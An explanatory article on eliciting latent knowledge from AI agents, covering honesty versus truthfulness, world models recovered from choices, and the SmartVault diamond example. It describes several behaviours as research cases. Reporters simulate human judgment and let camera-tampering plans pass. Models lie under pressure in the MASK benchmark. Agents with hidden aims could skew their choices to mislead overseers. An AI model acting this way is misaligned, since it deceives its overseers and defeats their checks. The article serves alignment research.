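# Getting honest predictions about the world from capable AI agents

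## What is being asked for when an AI is asked for an honest prediction?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It may write and run code, steer a robot or place orders on someone's behalf. To choose well, it has to predict the results of its actions, and a sufficiently capable agent may do this better than the people who rely on it. Those people would benefit from knowing what the agent expects before it acts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. It is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers want.

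### World models and planning

An agent's predictions come from its *world model*, the internal representation it uses to work out what will happen, including what would happen if it acted in a given way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before moving. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture brought the same idea into machine learning in 1990, with a program that learns a model from experience and plans with it.

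Most uses of the term "world model" share a basic function. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a world model as one that takes the current state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly, so that the model starts from the history of the interaction and may take a sequence of candidate actions. The history matters because an agent rarely sees the full state of its surroundings and has to infer the rest.

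A planning system uses a world model in a loop. It proposes many courses of action, and for each one the world model predicts "if I do A, then B follows". The system rates every B and carries out the course of action with the best rating. Nobody finds out whether the other predictions were right, because those courses of action are never carried out.

People have reason to want these predictions even when the plans seem to work. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. Its predictor takes in the camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted pictures, and the system searches for actions that lead to pictures they like. But a plan that swaps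 the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce just as pleasing a picture as a plan that stops the thief. Extra cameras help up to a point, but people would then need them to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

However, the predictor could hardly have predicted the camera image correctly without representing the tampering somewhere, because what the camera shows afterwards depends on it. If people could ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and get an answer that reflects what the predictor represents, they could reject the plan without understanding how it works.

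### Truthful and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) develops a definition of "the predictor's own view" using a more mundane example, an AI that receives weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports contain readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. Sunshine influences the other readings, so the AI can use them to guess how sunny it was.

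Friedl and colleagues call a variable *observable* for an agent if the agent has direct access to its value when making a decision. Every other variable is *latent* for that agent. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer and can change. Neptune was latent for astronomers who had only inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In ELK, "latent" means latent for the person who asks the question. Developers who cannot observe the sunshine cannot check answers about it, so they cannot directly reward the right ones.

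The wind looks easier because the station has a gauge. In one version of the example, though, the gauge jams and always shows "no wind" afterwards, and the system learns of this. A capable system will then stop repeating the reading and rely instead on how often the wind blows there and what the remaining instruments indicate, provided its reward depends on the actual weather. The developers might, for example, check its answers against a different station.

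Suppose, for example, that the wind blows on 60 per cent of days, and that it rains on 40 per cent of windy days and 15 per cent of calm ones. Today it is raining. Windy wet days make up 0.60 × 0.40 = 24 per cent of all days, and calm wet days make up 0.40 × 0.15 = 6 per cent. The system's probability of wind is therefore 24/30, or 80 per cent. The jammed gauge doesn't change this probability, because it would show "no wind" either way.

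With this in hand, the two main definitions are short. An answer is *truthful* if it is true: the system says that a variable Y has the value y, and Y does have the value y. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues write the condition, in slightly simplified notation, as

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ,

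where o stands for everything the system observes and P for the probabilities in its own model of the world. Truthfulness compares the answer with the world, and honesty compares it with the system's model. On our wet day the honest answer is "windy", whatever the weather is actually doing.

| Actual weather | Answer | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy | "Windy" | Yes | Yes |
| Calm | "Windy" | Yes | No |
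| Calm | "No wind" | No | Yes |
| Windy | "No wind" | No | No |

One wet day in five is calm, and on that day the honest answer is false because the system lacked information, not because it did anything wrong. Honest mistakes can also come from a faulty world model. A second system might not realise that the gauge is stuck and believe instead that it works but gives a wrong reading 5 per cent of the time. When it rains and the gauge reads "no wind", this system puts the probability of wind at about 17 per cent and answers "no wind". That answer is also honest, but it is wrong on four wet days out of five.

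The third row of the table matters most for ELK. Suppose the developers don't know the gauge is jammed and grade answers against its reading. A system that knows about the jam may still say "no wind", because the developers will mark that answer correct. On a calm day the answer is true, so anyone who checked it against the weather would also mark it correct, even though the system was reporting the gauge's reading and believed something else.

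All this assumes that an AI system has beliefs, which philosophers dispute. Friedl and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating the beliefs as a causal model with probabilities attached, and they make no claim about minds or consciousness.

### Accuracy and calibration

A system is *accurate*, in the sense used here, if its beliefs match the facts. It can still misreport those beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty in language models measure accuracy, so a model that merely knows more appears more honest.

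Their test measures honesty separately from accuracy. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, such as drafting a press statement. They then ask the model about that fact several times in neutral terms, take a consistent reply as its belief, and compare that belief with the statement it made under pressure. Of the 30 models tested, none in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

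The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for current models. The method is also limited for ELK because it infers a model's belief from what the model says when nothing pushes it to lie, so a model that also concealed its belief in that neutral setting would pass. The test also uses facts that people already know.

*Calibration* is a property of stated probabilities over many cases, so no single answer can show it. A forecaster is calibrated if, on the days when it gives an 80 per cent chance of wind, the wind blows about 80 per cent of the time. A calibrated forecaster can still be dishonest. In our example, the wind blows on 60 per cent of days, so a weather system that gave a 60 per cent chance every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but on wet days it would not be reporting its real estimate of 80 per cent.

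The definition of honesty above depends only on which answer is most probable, not on how probable it is. On a dry day with the gauge jammed, the same arithmetic puts the chance of wind at 51 per cent, and the honest answer is "windy", just as it is at 80 per cent. Friedl and colleagues chose the best guess because language models mostly assert things in ordinary sentences, and they note that a question can also ask for a probability or an expected value. The probability is more useful to someone deciding whether to send a crane operator up, because "no wind" can be an honest answer even when the chance of wind is 49 per cent.

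### When honest answers are also true

People who ask for predictions want true ones, and honesty alone does not deliver them. Friedl and colleagues prove that the gap closes for an agent that is capable enough and well enough informed. For such an agent, the honest ways of answering questions about Y are exactly the truthful ones. The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's observations must settle the question. For anything it might observe, one value of Y must be the most likely, and that value must practically always be the true one. (The paper shows that this amounts to the observations giving the true value a probability of 1.)
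- The agent must do nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment, jammed instruments included. The measure is *regret*, the expected reward that it loses compared with the best policy available.
- The best policy must depend on the facts, so that some change in them would call for different behaviour. The agent's answer must also affect its reward directly, and not by way of changing the world.
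- The agent and reality must share the same set of variables, and the agent must not misperceive what it observes.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which holds for almost all environments of this kind. The theorem implies that an agent with low regret has a nearly correct causal model, whose probabilities have errors that shrink in proportion to the regret. If the observations settle the question, the agent's probability for the true value is therefore 1 minus a small error. When that error is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

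It is unclear how far this applies to forecasts. The jammed gauge breaks the first condition, since rain leaves a one-in-five chance of calm that no amount of capability will remove. Most predictions about the future probably break it too. The third condition fails whenever people act on an answer and so change the outcome it was about, which is common when the question concerns the consequences of a plan. Friedl and colleagues point to a partial extension of the Richens and Everitt result to cases where the agent's decision affects its environment.

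The theorem is still useful to developers. They cannot see a system's beliefs, but they can sometimes check facts, and a system that seeks reward for true answers does best by stating its best guess, even when that guess might be wrong. In our example, answering "windy" earns the reward on 80 per cent of wet days, and answering "no wind" earns it on 20 per cent. This argument concerns incentives during training, and the same paper proves that feedback on behaviour alone, however correct, cannot guarantee honesty outside training.

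### From oracles to latent knowledge

The idea of getting answers from a powerful AI without letting it act freely in the world is older than today's language models. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "Oracle AI" for a system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the design at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They started from the concern that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future, a problem that had proved harder than expected to solve in general. Restricting the system to answering questions seemed more tractable, but they still found considerable challenges. They discussed how to measure an oracle's accuracy, how to confine it physically, the risk that it would manipulate the people it talked to, and which questions were safe to ask. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017)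 returned to the subject in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*.

In a series of posts in 2021, Paul Christiano considered a machine learning model trained on video and on people's answers to questions about what happens next. He wanted the model to work out what is going on and describe it in ordinary language, but the same training could produce a model that instead predicts what the people would have answered. Suppose somebody is going to blackmail Alice tomorrow and the people supplying the answers would never notice. When asked, the first model would mention the blackmail and the second would leave it out. Confining the second model wouldn't fix this, because it is answering questions exactly as it was trained to. That December, Christiano's report with Cotra and Xu named the problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

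### Why predictions are only part of alignment

A harbour master deciding whether the ferry should sail needs more than a true forecast of the wind, because someone also has to judge how bad a delay or an accident would be. An agent could also honestly and correctly report that its plan will sink the ferry and then carry out the plan, if nothing connects its choice of action to what it tells people. Alignment covers an agent's goals and choice of action as well as its reports, and each of these can go wrong because the training objective was badly chosen or because the trained system pursues something other than that objective.

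Christiano nevertheless expects a great deal from this one part. In the abstract of his talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, announced by Gerlach, he said he would argue that eliciting a model's knowledge would go "much of the way" towards deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only for the easiest questions, where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knows or how to put it into words. One such question is whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can decide for themselves that they want it to stay there, but they lack a reliable answer about where it will be when the plan is too complicated to follow.

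## Does a capable agent have a world model, and can its predictions be recovered from its choices?

People can only ask an agent for its predictions if it makes some. In the diamond example, the designers built a predictor into the system. Many AI systems are *model-free*, which means they learn by trial and error which action to take in which situation, and no part of them is designed to predict what happens next. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that an agent that does well across a wide enough range of conditions or goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody designed one into it. This limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that all intelligent behaviour could arise without one, because an agent can look at the world instead of representing it. The proofs also describe how to recover the model without asking the agent anything, by offering it choices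 and watching what it picks.

### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that make a single decision on partial information and have to keep deciding well after a *distributional shift*. Such a shift is a change in how the environment produces what the agent sees, like the jammed wind gauge. They proved that low regret under a large set of shifts requires an approximate *causal model*, and Friedl and colleagues built on this theorem. A causal model covers which variables tend to go together and what would happen if something changed one of them. If the agent's decisions are perfect, the model is exact.

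The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a researcher can jam the gauge on any share of days and tells the agent the share. The researcher raises the share gradually and notes where the agent's decision switches. At that point the two decisions are equally good on average, and since the researcher knows the rewards, this gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations determine the whole model, including which variables influence which. The converse also holds, because anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions for the shifted conditions.

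The theorem doesn't cover decisions that change the world, but we mostly want an agent to predict the effects of its own actions.

### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do affect their environment. The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a). A full table of these probabilities is a world model, because any plan can be simulated by chaining them together. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the probabilities stay constant, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

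The agent is given a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals ("go to the kitchen, then start the dishwasher") or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The *failure rate* δ measures the agent's competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best strategy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time.

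Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of any such agent determine the transition probabilities, up to an error that depends on n and δ. The result holds regardless of how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

### Recovering a probability step by step

Suppose a robot stands in front of a door that sticks, and we want to know how likely the door is to open when the robot pushes it. The procedure goes as follows:

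1. Choose a number of trials, say ten pushes, and a threshold k.
2. Give the robot a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can turn left and then push the door ten times, closing it again whenever it opens, and it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. Or it can turn right and do the same, and it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.
3. Watch which way it turns. The pushes are the same either way, so the turn shows which result the robot is counting on.
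4. Start with a low threshold and raise it until the robot turns left. Divide that threshold by the number of pushes.

A low threshold favours turning right and a high one favours turning left. The robot should switch close to the number of openings it expects. If the door really opens on 30 per cent of pushes, the binomial distribution gives these chances for ten pushes:

| k | At most k openings (left) | More than k openings (right) | Flawless robot | Robot with δ = 0.5 |
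|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right | Either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left | Either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left | Left |

The flawless robot first turns left at k = 3, which gives an estimated probability of 3/10, or 0.3. The estimate is exact only because 0.3 is a whole number of tenths. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. With 100 pushes, the same robot has to switch between 28 and 32, so the estimate lies between 0.28 and 0.32.

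The general error bound, with P̂ for the estimate and P for the true transition probability, is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push adds two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. For the robot with δ = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.20 with ten pushes and 0.065 with a hundred. Making the goals four times as long roughly halves the bound. The bound is twice as large for an agent with a failure rate of 0.75 as for a flawless one. So a good model can be recovered even from an agent that usually fails, if its failure rate stays at that level on long enough goals.

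The bound is much less helpful for rare events. Suppose one push in a thousand breaks the door. Over 100 pushes the most likely number of breakages is zero, so a robot that predicts this risk correctly makes the same choices as one that predicts the door can never break, and the procedure returns a probability of 0 for both. At least one breakage becomes more likely than none only at 693 pushes, which requires a goal of depth 1,387. Recovering predictions about unlikely disasters would therefore require an agent that is competent over very long goals.

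The original proof also assumes that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for agents with a failure rate below one half. Some limit is necessary, because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which way to turn would achieve at least half the best success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the world. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

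### What the experiment found

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure, which offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

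At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 lowered these errors only slightly, to 0.155 and 0.031. One would expect this if the remaining error came mostly from what the agents had failed to learn.

The procedure worked well on average, even though every agent failed completely on some of the goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. This is encouraging because real agents are also good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from this unevenness and certifies a model one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition.

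However, the agents in the experiment planned with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that a world model emerges in an agent built without one. The environment was also very small, with only 20 states.

### The comparison with bets

Decision theorists had long inferred people's probabilities from their bets. The statistician Leonard Savage set out much of the theory, including in a 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a simple version, in which someone chooses between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. The choice shows which they think more likely. Replacing Q with a lottery of known odds, and adjusting those odds until the person switches, gives their probability for P.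 The threshold k in the door example serves the same purpose as the lottery's odds.

By Savage's theorem, a person whose choices are consistent enough acts as if they had certain probabilities and desires, but those probabilities may be badly wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that one can even fit beliefs and desires to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem recovers facts about the world because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world.

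An honest answer has to match the agent's own model, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues offer a variant of the theorem in which the agent only has to do nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same error bound. A robot that wrongly believes the door opens half the time would keep turning right until k = 5, and the procedure would return 0.5.

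Bets also depend on the person wanting the money. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model cannot receive a payment and might not care about one even if it could, and the same problem affects payments for accurate forecasts. In the door example, the assigned goal takes the place of the money.

### Agents with aims of their own

The procedure works only if the agent pursues whatever goal it is given, though the agent is never asked to tell the truth. An agent with a different aim could choose left or right to make people believe whatever probability suited that aim. It would fail only at the test goal, which it doesn't care about.

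The theorem excludes this by assuming a low failure rate, which overseers would struggle to check. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible strategy, and overseers would need the probabilities they are trying to find to know how well that strategy does. They could let the robot push the door a hundred times and count, but then they would have measured the probability themselves. Nobody can run such trials for a theft or an explosion, and the assumption that the agent can always get back to where it started also fails in those cases.

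An observer learns even less from only watching an agent do its normal job. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in new conditions. It makes the generous assumption that the agent maximises a reward the observer knows and has correctly learned what its actions do in the current conditions. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatment A, which works for 40 per cent of patients, and treatment B, which works for 60 per cent. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

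Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit everything anyone has observed, including how blood pressure is related to recovery under each treatment. In one model, the new patients recover 20 per cent of the time with A and 80 per cent with B; in the other, the rates are 80 per cent with A and 40 per cent with B. The AI might have learned either model, so an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

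Observations from more environments narrow the range of possible models and sometimes rule a decision out. But if the agent has learned a different goal from the one the observer sees, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the agent's behaviour gives no information about what it will do in other environments. If the two goals are closely correlated, the observer can still draw weaker conclusions.

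### Why short-sighted agents may need no model

Long goals also matter because, as Richens and colleagues proved, nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next state, even if its choices are perfect.

Suppose a short-sighted agent has two switches for a lamp, and we tell it to turn the lamp on right now. It needs to know which switch is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent. The size of the chances matters when a goal involves several attempts, because the agent has to weigh, for example, three successes in a row against one failure. A short-sighted agent might still have a detailed world model, but its choices don't prove that it does.

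The 2024 theorem applies to single decisions, so it covers a short-sighted agent that also has to adapt to many changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, if rain and a wet road always appear in the same time step, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody starts hosing down the road.

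### From transition probabilities to answers

Even with a perfect table of transition probabilities, the guard can't tell whether the diamond is safe. The procedure starts from a list of states written in advance and defines every goal in terms of that list. To ask about the diamond, people would have to say which states count as "the diamond is still there". If they could recognise those states reliably, they would already have solved much of the problem.

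Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that navigates with a camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The drone can work out the shapes of the objects around it from the LiDAR data, but its operator, who receives the same data, sees only a cloud of points. A model that predicts the next cloud of points would be no use to the operator. This is a case of ontology mismatch, in which the AI and people use different concepts to model the world.

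The procedure is also impractical for a building full of cameras, which has far too many states. It recovers combinations of state, action and next state one at a time, and the experiment's 20 states and 5 actions already give 2,000 of them.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Richens and colleagues are careful to say that their theorem proves a world model is encoded in the agent's choices, and that it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal state of a language model should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

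- *Accuracy*: the state should mostly match the facts on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it should respect logic and probability, and survive rewording. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state should work for geography, arithmetic and everything else.
- *Use*: the state should help determine what the model does.

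They look inside the model because its behaviour gave them too little evidence. In 2024 they were considering systems that only produced text. Agents that carry out long tasks produce much more behaviour to study, though the objections above about hidden aims apply to that behaviour.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a state tracks truth, because testers can only use questions whose answers are settled. On those questions, the true answers are also easy to check online and accepted by scientists, so a state that tracks either of those properties instead would pass. Coherence isn't enough either, because what most people believe can also be fairly coherent.

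The probabilities recovered from the robot's choices only partly meet these requirements. They are accurate if the robot is competent. They may not be coherent, because the procedure estimates each outcome separately. With ten pushes and a failure rate of 0.5, the estimates for "opens" and "stays shut" could add up to anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The same recovery method works for every transition, which resembles uniformity, but the recovered probabilities need not correspond to any single state inside the robot.

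The evidence does not show that an agent uses the probabilities that can be recovered from its choices. The theorem would also apply to a robot that looked up the right action for every history and every goal in a huge table. The robot's choices would determine the transition probabilities as fully as a planner's would, but no part of the table would represent how likely the door is to open. Nobody could build such a table for a complicated world, so a real agent probably does compute something like that probability. To establish this, researchers would have to find the internal state that represents the probability and check that changing it changes what the agent does.

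## Why can an AI trained on correct answers still give dishonest ones?

People could train an AI to answer questions whose answers they already know, then ask it in plain English what it predicts, instead of working out its predictions from its choices. Christiano and colleagues start with this plan, and much of their report explains why it might fail even if every answer in the training data is correct.

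### The SmartVault and its reporter

The building with the diamond is called the SmartVault. Its search procedure picks a sequence of actions whose predicted footage people would like. Nobody could watch all the predicted footage, so a separate model learns to imitate people's ratings.

In a simplified picture, the predictor works out what is going on in the vault and then turns the result into images. The developers add a *reporter*, which answers questions using what the predictor has worked out. In a neural network, the reporter could be extra output layers attached to the same internal computation.

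To train the reporter, the developers need questions with known answers. They first let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. People answer questions about each episode, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers hope it will keep answering correctly once a far more capable AI runs the vault.

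### Two networks and two reporters

To find out what the reporter might learn instead, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a *Bayesian network*. Such a network has a node for each uncertain fact and arrows that show which facts directly influence which others. *Inference* means using the known values of some nodes to calculate probabilities for the rest. The predictor's network has nodes for the action sequence and the footage before and after it. Other nodes between these represent anything from the position of the diamond to the voltage on a wire.

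The people who label the episodes have a network too. It contains the same footage and actions, but the nodes in between represent the world as people think of it. The reporter could learn to fill in those nodes in either of two ways.

A *direct translator* converts the predictor's conclusions into people's terms. People might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, whose value is what is at that point. The translator searches those nodes for the diamond and checks which of the people's values matches its location.

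A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It then runs inference in the people's network and gives the answer people would reach after watching the same footage.

Suppose a plan swaps the diamond for a good fake, and the predictor gives the real diamond a 2 per cent chance of still being there. People can't follow the plan. Before looking at the screen, they would give the diamond a 90 per cent chance of staying, and they think the camera would show a diamond only 1 per cent of the time if the real one were gone. Once they see a diamond on the screen, they raise their estimate to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.01), or about 99.9 per cent. The direct translator reports the predictor's 2 per cent, while the human simulator reports the people's 99.9 per cent.

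None of this shows up in training, because there the people's conclusions are right:

| Episode | Camera shows | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a trap stops the thief | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: the thief escapes with the diamond | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Training: someone tapes a photo over the lens, crookedly | Obvious photo | "No" | "No" | "No" |
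| Later: the plan swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Diamond | "Yes" (wrong) | "No" | "Yes" |

The translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score on the training episodes, so the score doesn't favor either reporter. Christiano and colleagues are somewhat hopeful that training would find the translator, because the predictor has to model the situation anyway and translating that model may be the most natural way to answer. But they have no argument that it would. If training finds the human simulator, the search will again choose plans that fool people, and the reporter's answers will describe those plans as successful.

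### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a two-player game. A *builder* proposes a training strategy. A *breaker* describes a world in which it might go wrong, including how the predictor and the people reason there. The builder says what the reporter ought to do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the story is inconsistent or that training would avoid the bad reporter. If the objections fail, the builder must propose a new strategy. When the builder proposes training on easy questions, the breaker's bad reporter is the human simulator.

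The breaker has to find a case where the system understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake, "the diamond is still there" is plainly wrong. If someone exchanges the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, people could reasonably disagree about the right answer, so the case doesn't count. Under this restriction, called *narrow elicitation*, the aim is to get honest answers only to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer.

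People don't need to be able to understand how the thief did it, as long as they can understand the result. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s announcement of its report, Charlie Steiner had no objection to a method limited to questions that people are basically competent to judge. He worried about assuming that competence until something goes wrong, because what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world. ARC admitted that it had no precise definition of an unambiguous question, but argued that it didn't need one yet because existing strategies already failed on clear cases.

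A more basic objection is that no real AI is a tidy Bayesian network. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they want a strategy that works however the AI thinks, including as a Bayesian network. They set such a demanding standard because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to replace it. The drawback is that a counterexample shows only that a failure is possible. We can learn how often real training would produce one only by running experiments.

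The game also makes it easy to reject ideas on paper. In another post, the Alignment Research Center gave one or two counterexamples to each of several outside researchers' proposals.

### Letting the tamperer label the data

The human simulator does well because the labels come from people who watched the footage. So the builder looks for episodes where the footage fools the people watching but someone else knows the truth. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the others, and then label the episode.

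The operator has an advantage over the watchers, who may not think of the weakness the operator exploits. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A watcher thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the watcher gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

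The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough watcher, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter still does all its inference in the people's network, but as well as it can. If the predictor has detected the operator's trick, the reporter can detect it too, because a person thought of it. If the predictor has missed the trick, the direct translator will miss it as well, so in both cases the training data again give the translator no advantage.

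The two reporters start to give different answers once the AI uses knowledge that no person has. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that physicists haven't discovered. The thorough watcher could check every weakness known to humanity and find nothing wrong. Even a simulated operator wouldn't help, because a person who carried out this attack would probably have found it by accident and be as surprised as everyone else.

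### Teaching people what the AI knows

If the problem is that people don't know enough, the builder can try to teach them. AI assistants could do research, explain the results and help the operator think of attacks that no one would come up with unaided. One proposal for keeping such assistants trustworthy is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well.

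Even so, the assistants might take too much computation to train. The predictor got its knowledge from *gradient descent*, which adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. People learn by forming hypotheses, running experiments and following arguments. There is no particular reason to expect both methods to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computation than training one like AlphaFold, which only predicts the protein's shape.

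The amount of computation matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more than training the AI without any reporter. Otherwise, developers would be tempted to leave the reporter out. Within that limit, people might never learn about the transistors. A reporter that reasons with the best understanding people can reach under the same limit would then pass every test they could set and still miss the attack.

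The builder's last attempt, called *imitative generalisation*, uses gradient descent to improve people's own picture of the world. The developers search for the change to the people's network that would let people predict the footage best. People then adopt the improved network and use it to operate the vault and label the episodes. If the search is as efficient as ordinary training, people end up knowing about as much as the predictor.

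But the people have to recognise their own concepts in the new network. Ideally, the search would add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the network that predicts best has no nodes for diamonds or robbers. The people could then forecast every pixel of the footage and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but by watching the program run we could perhaps discover in a few years which parts of it correspond to familiar things. The right correspondence might be obvious once we found it, but it is hard to say in advance how we would recognise it in any network we might be given. If we simply look for a correspondence that gives plausible answers, we may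 end up with a human simulator again.

### Ontology mismatch

The builder's last attempt fails because the AI's *ontology*, its set of concepts, may differ from ours, as the drone's did from its operator's. Christiano and colleagues mention several forms this could take:

- An AI might think in terms of atoms, or of vibrating strings, where people think of solid objects and liquids. They find this useful to imagine but not very likely.
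- An AI might predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any one person wants or believes.
- An AI's concepts might be neither finer nor coarser than ours, and might not even look like concepts to us. This worries them most. In 2021, they could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but not many others.

One precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead in the next step. In the example, the people in this universe see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They have learned to explain these counts with a handful of objects, such as a "D", which has size five and moves diagonally.

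The AI models every cell. Its direct translator must identify which pattern of cells makes up a D. When someone asks whether there is a D at a certain place and time, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern is there. The human simulator works out the counts and reports what people would infer from them. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same counts, the human simulator would report a D that didn't exist. The honest answer is clear here, even though the two ontologies share no objects.

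The honest answer can be clear in everyday cases too. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and somebody asks it at 7:06 whether a chair is the one they sat on at 7:05. The AI may have no concept of a lasting chair, but it should say "yes" if nothing has happened to the chair. If somebody has replaced the chair with a lookalike, "yes" is plainly wrong.

The honest answer is less clear when the people asking have a mistaken concept. Suppose people blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, and the AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say "yes" if a virus was going round, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people blame on miasma. If a poisoner picked the victims from the guest list, the answer should be "no". They wouldn't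 count a failure here against a training strategy, though, because what the word ought to mean is a question for philosophers.

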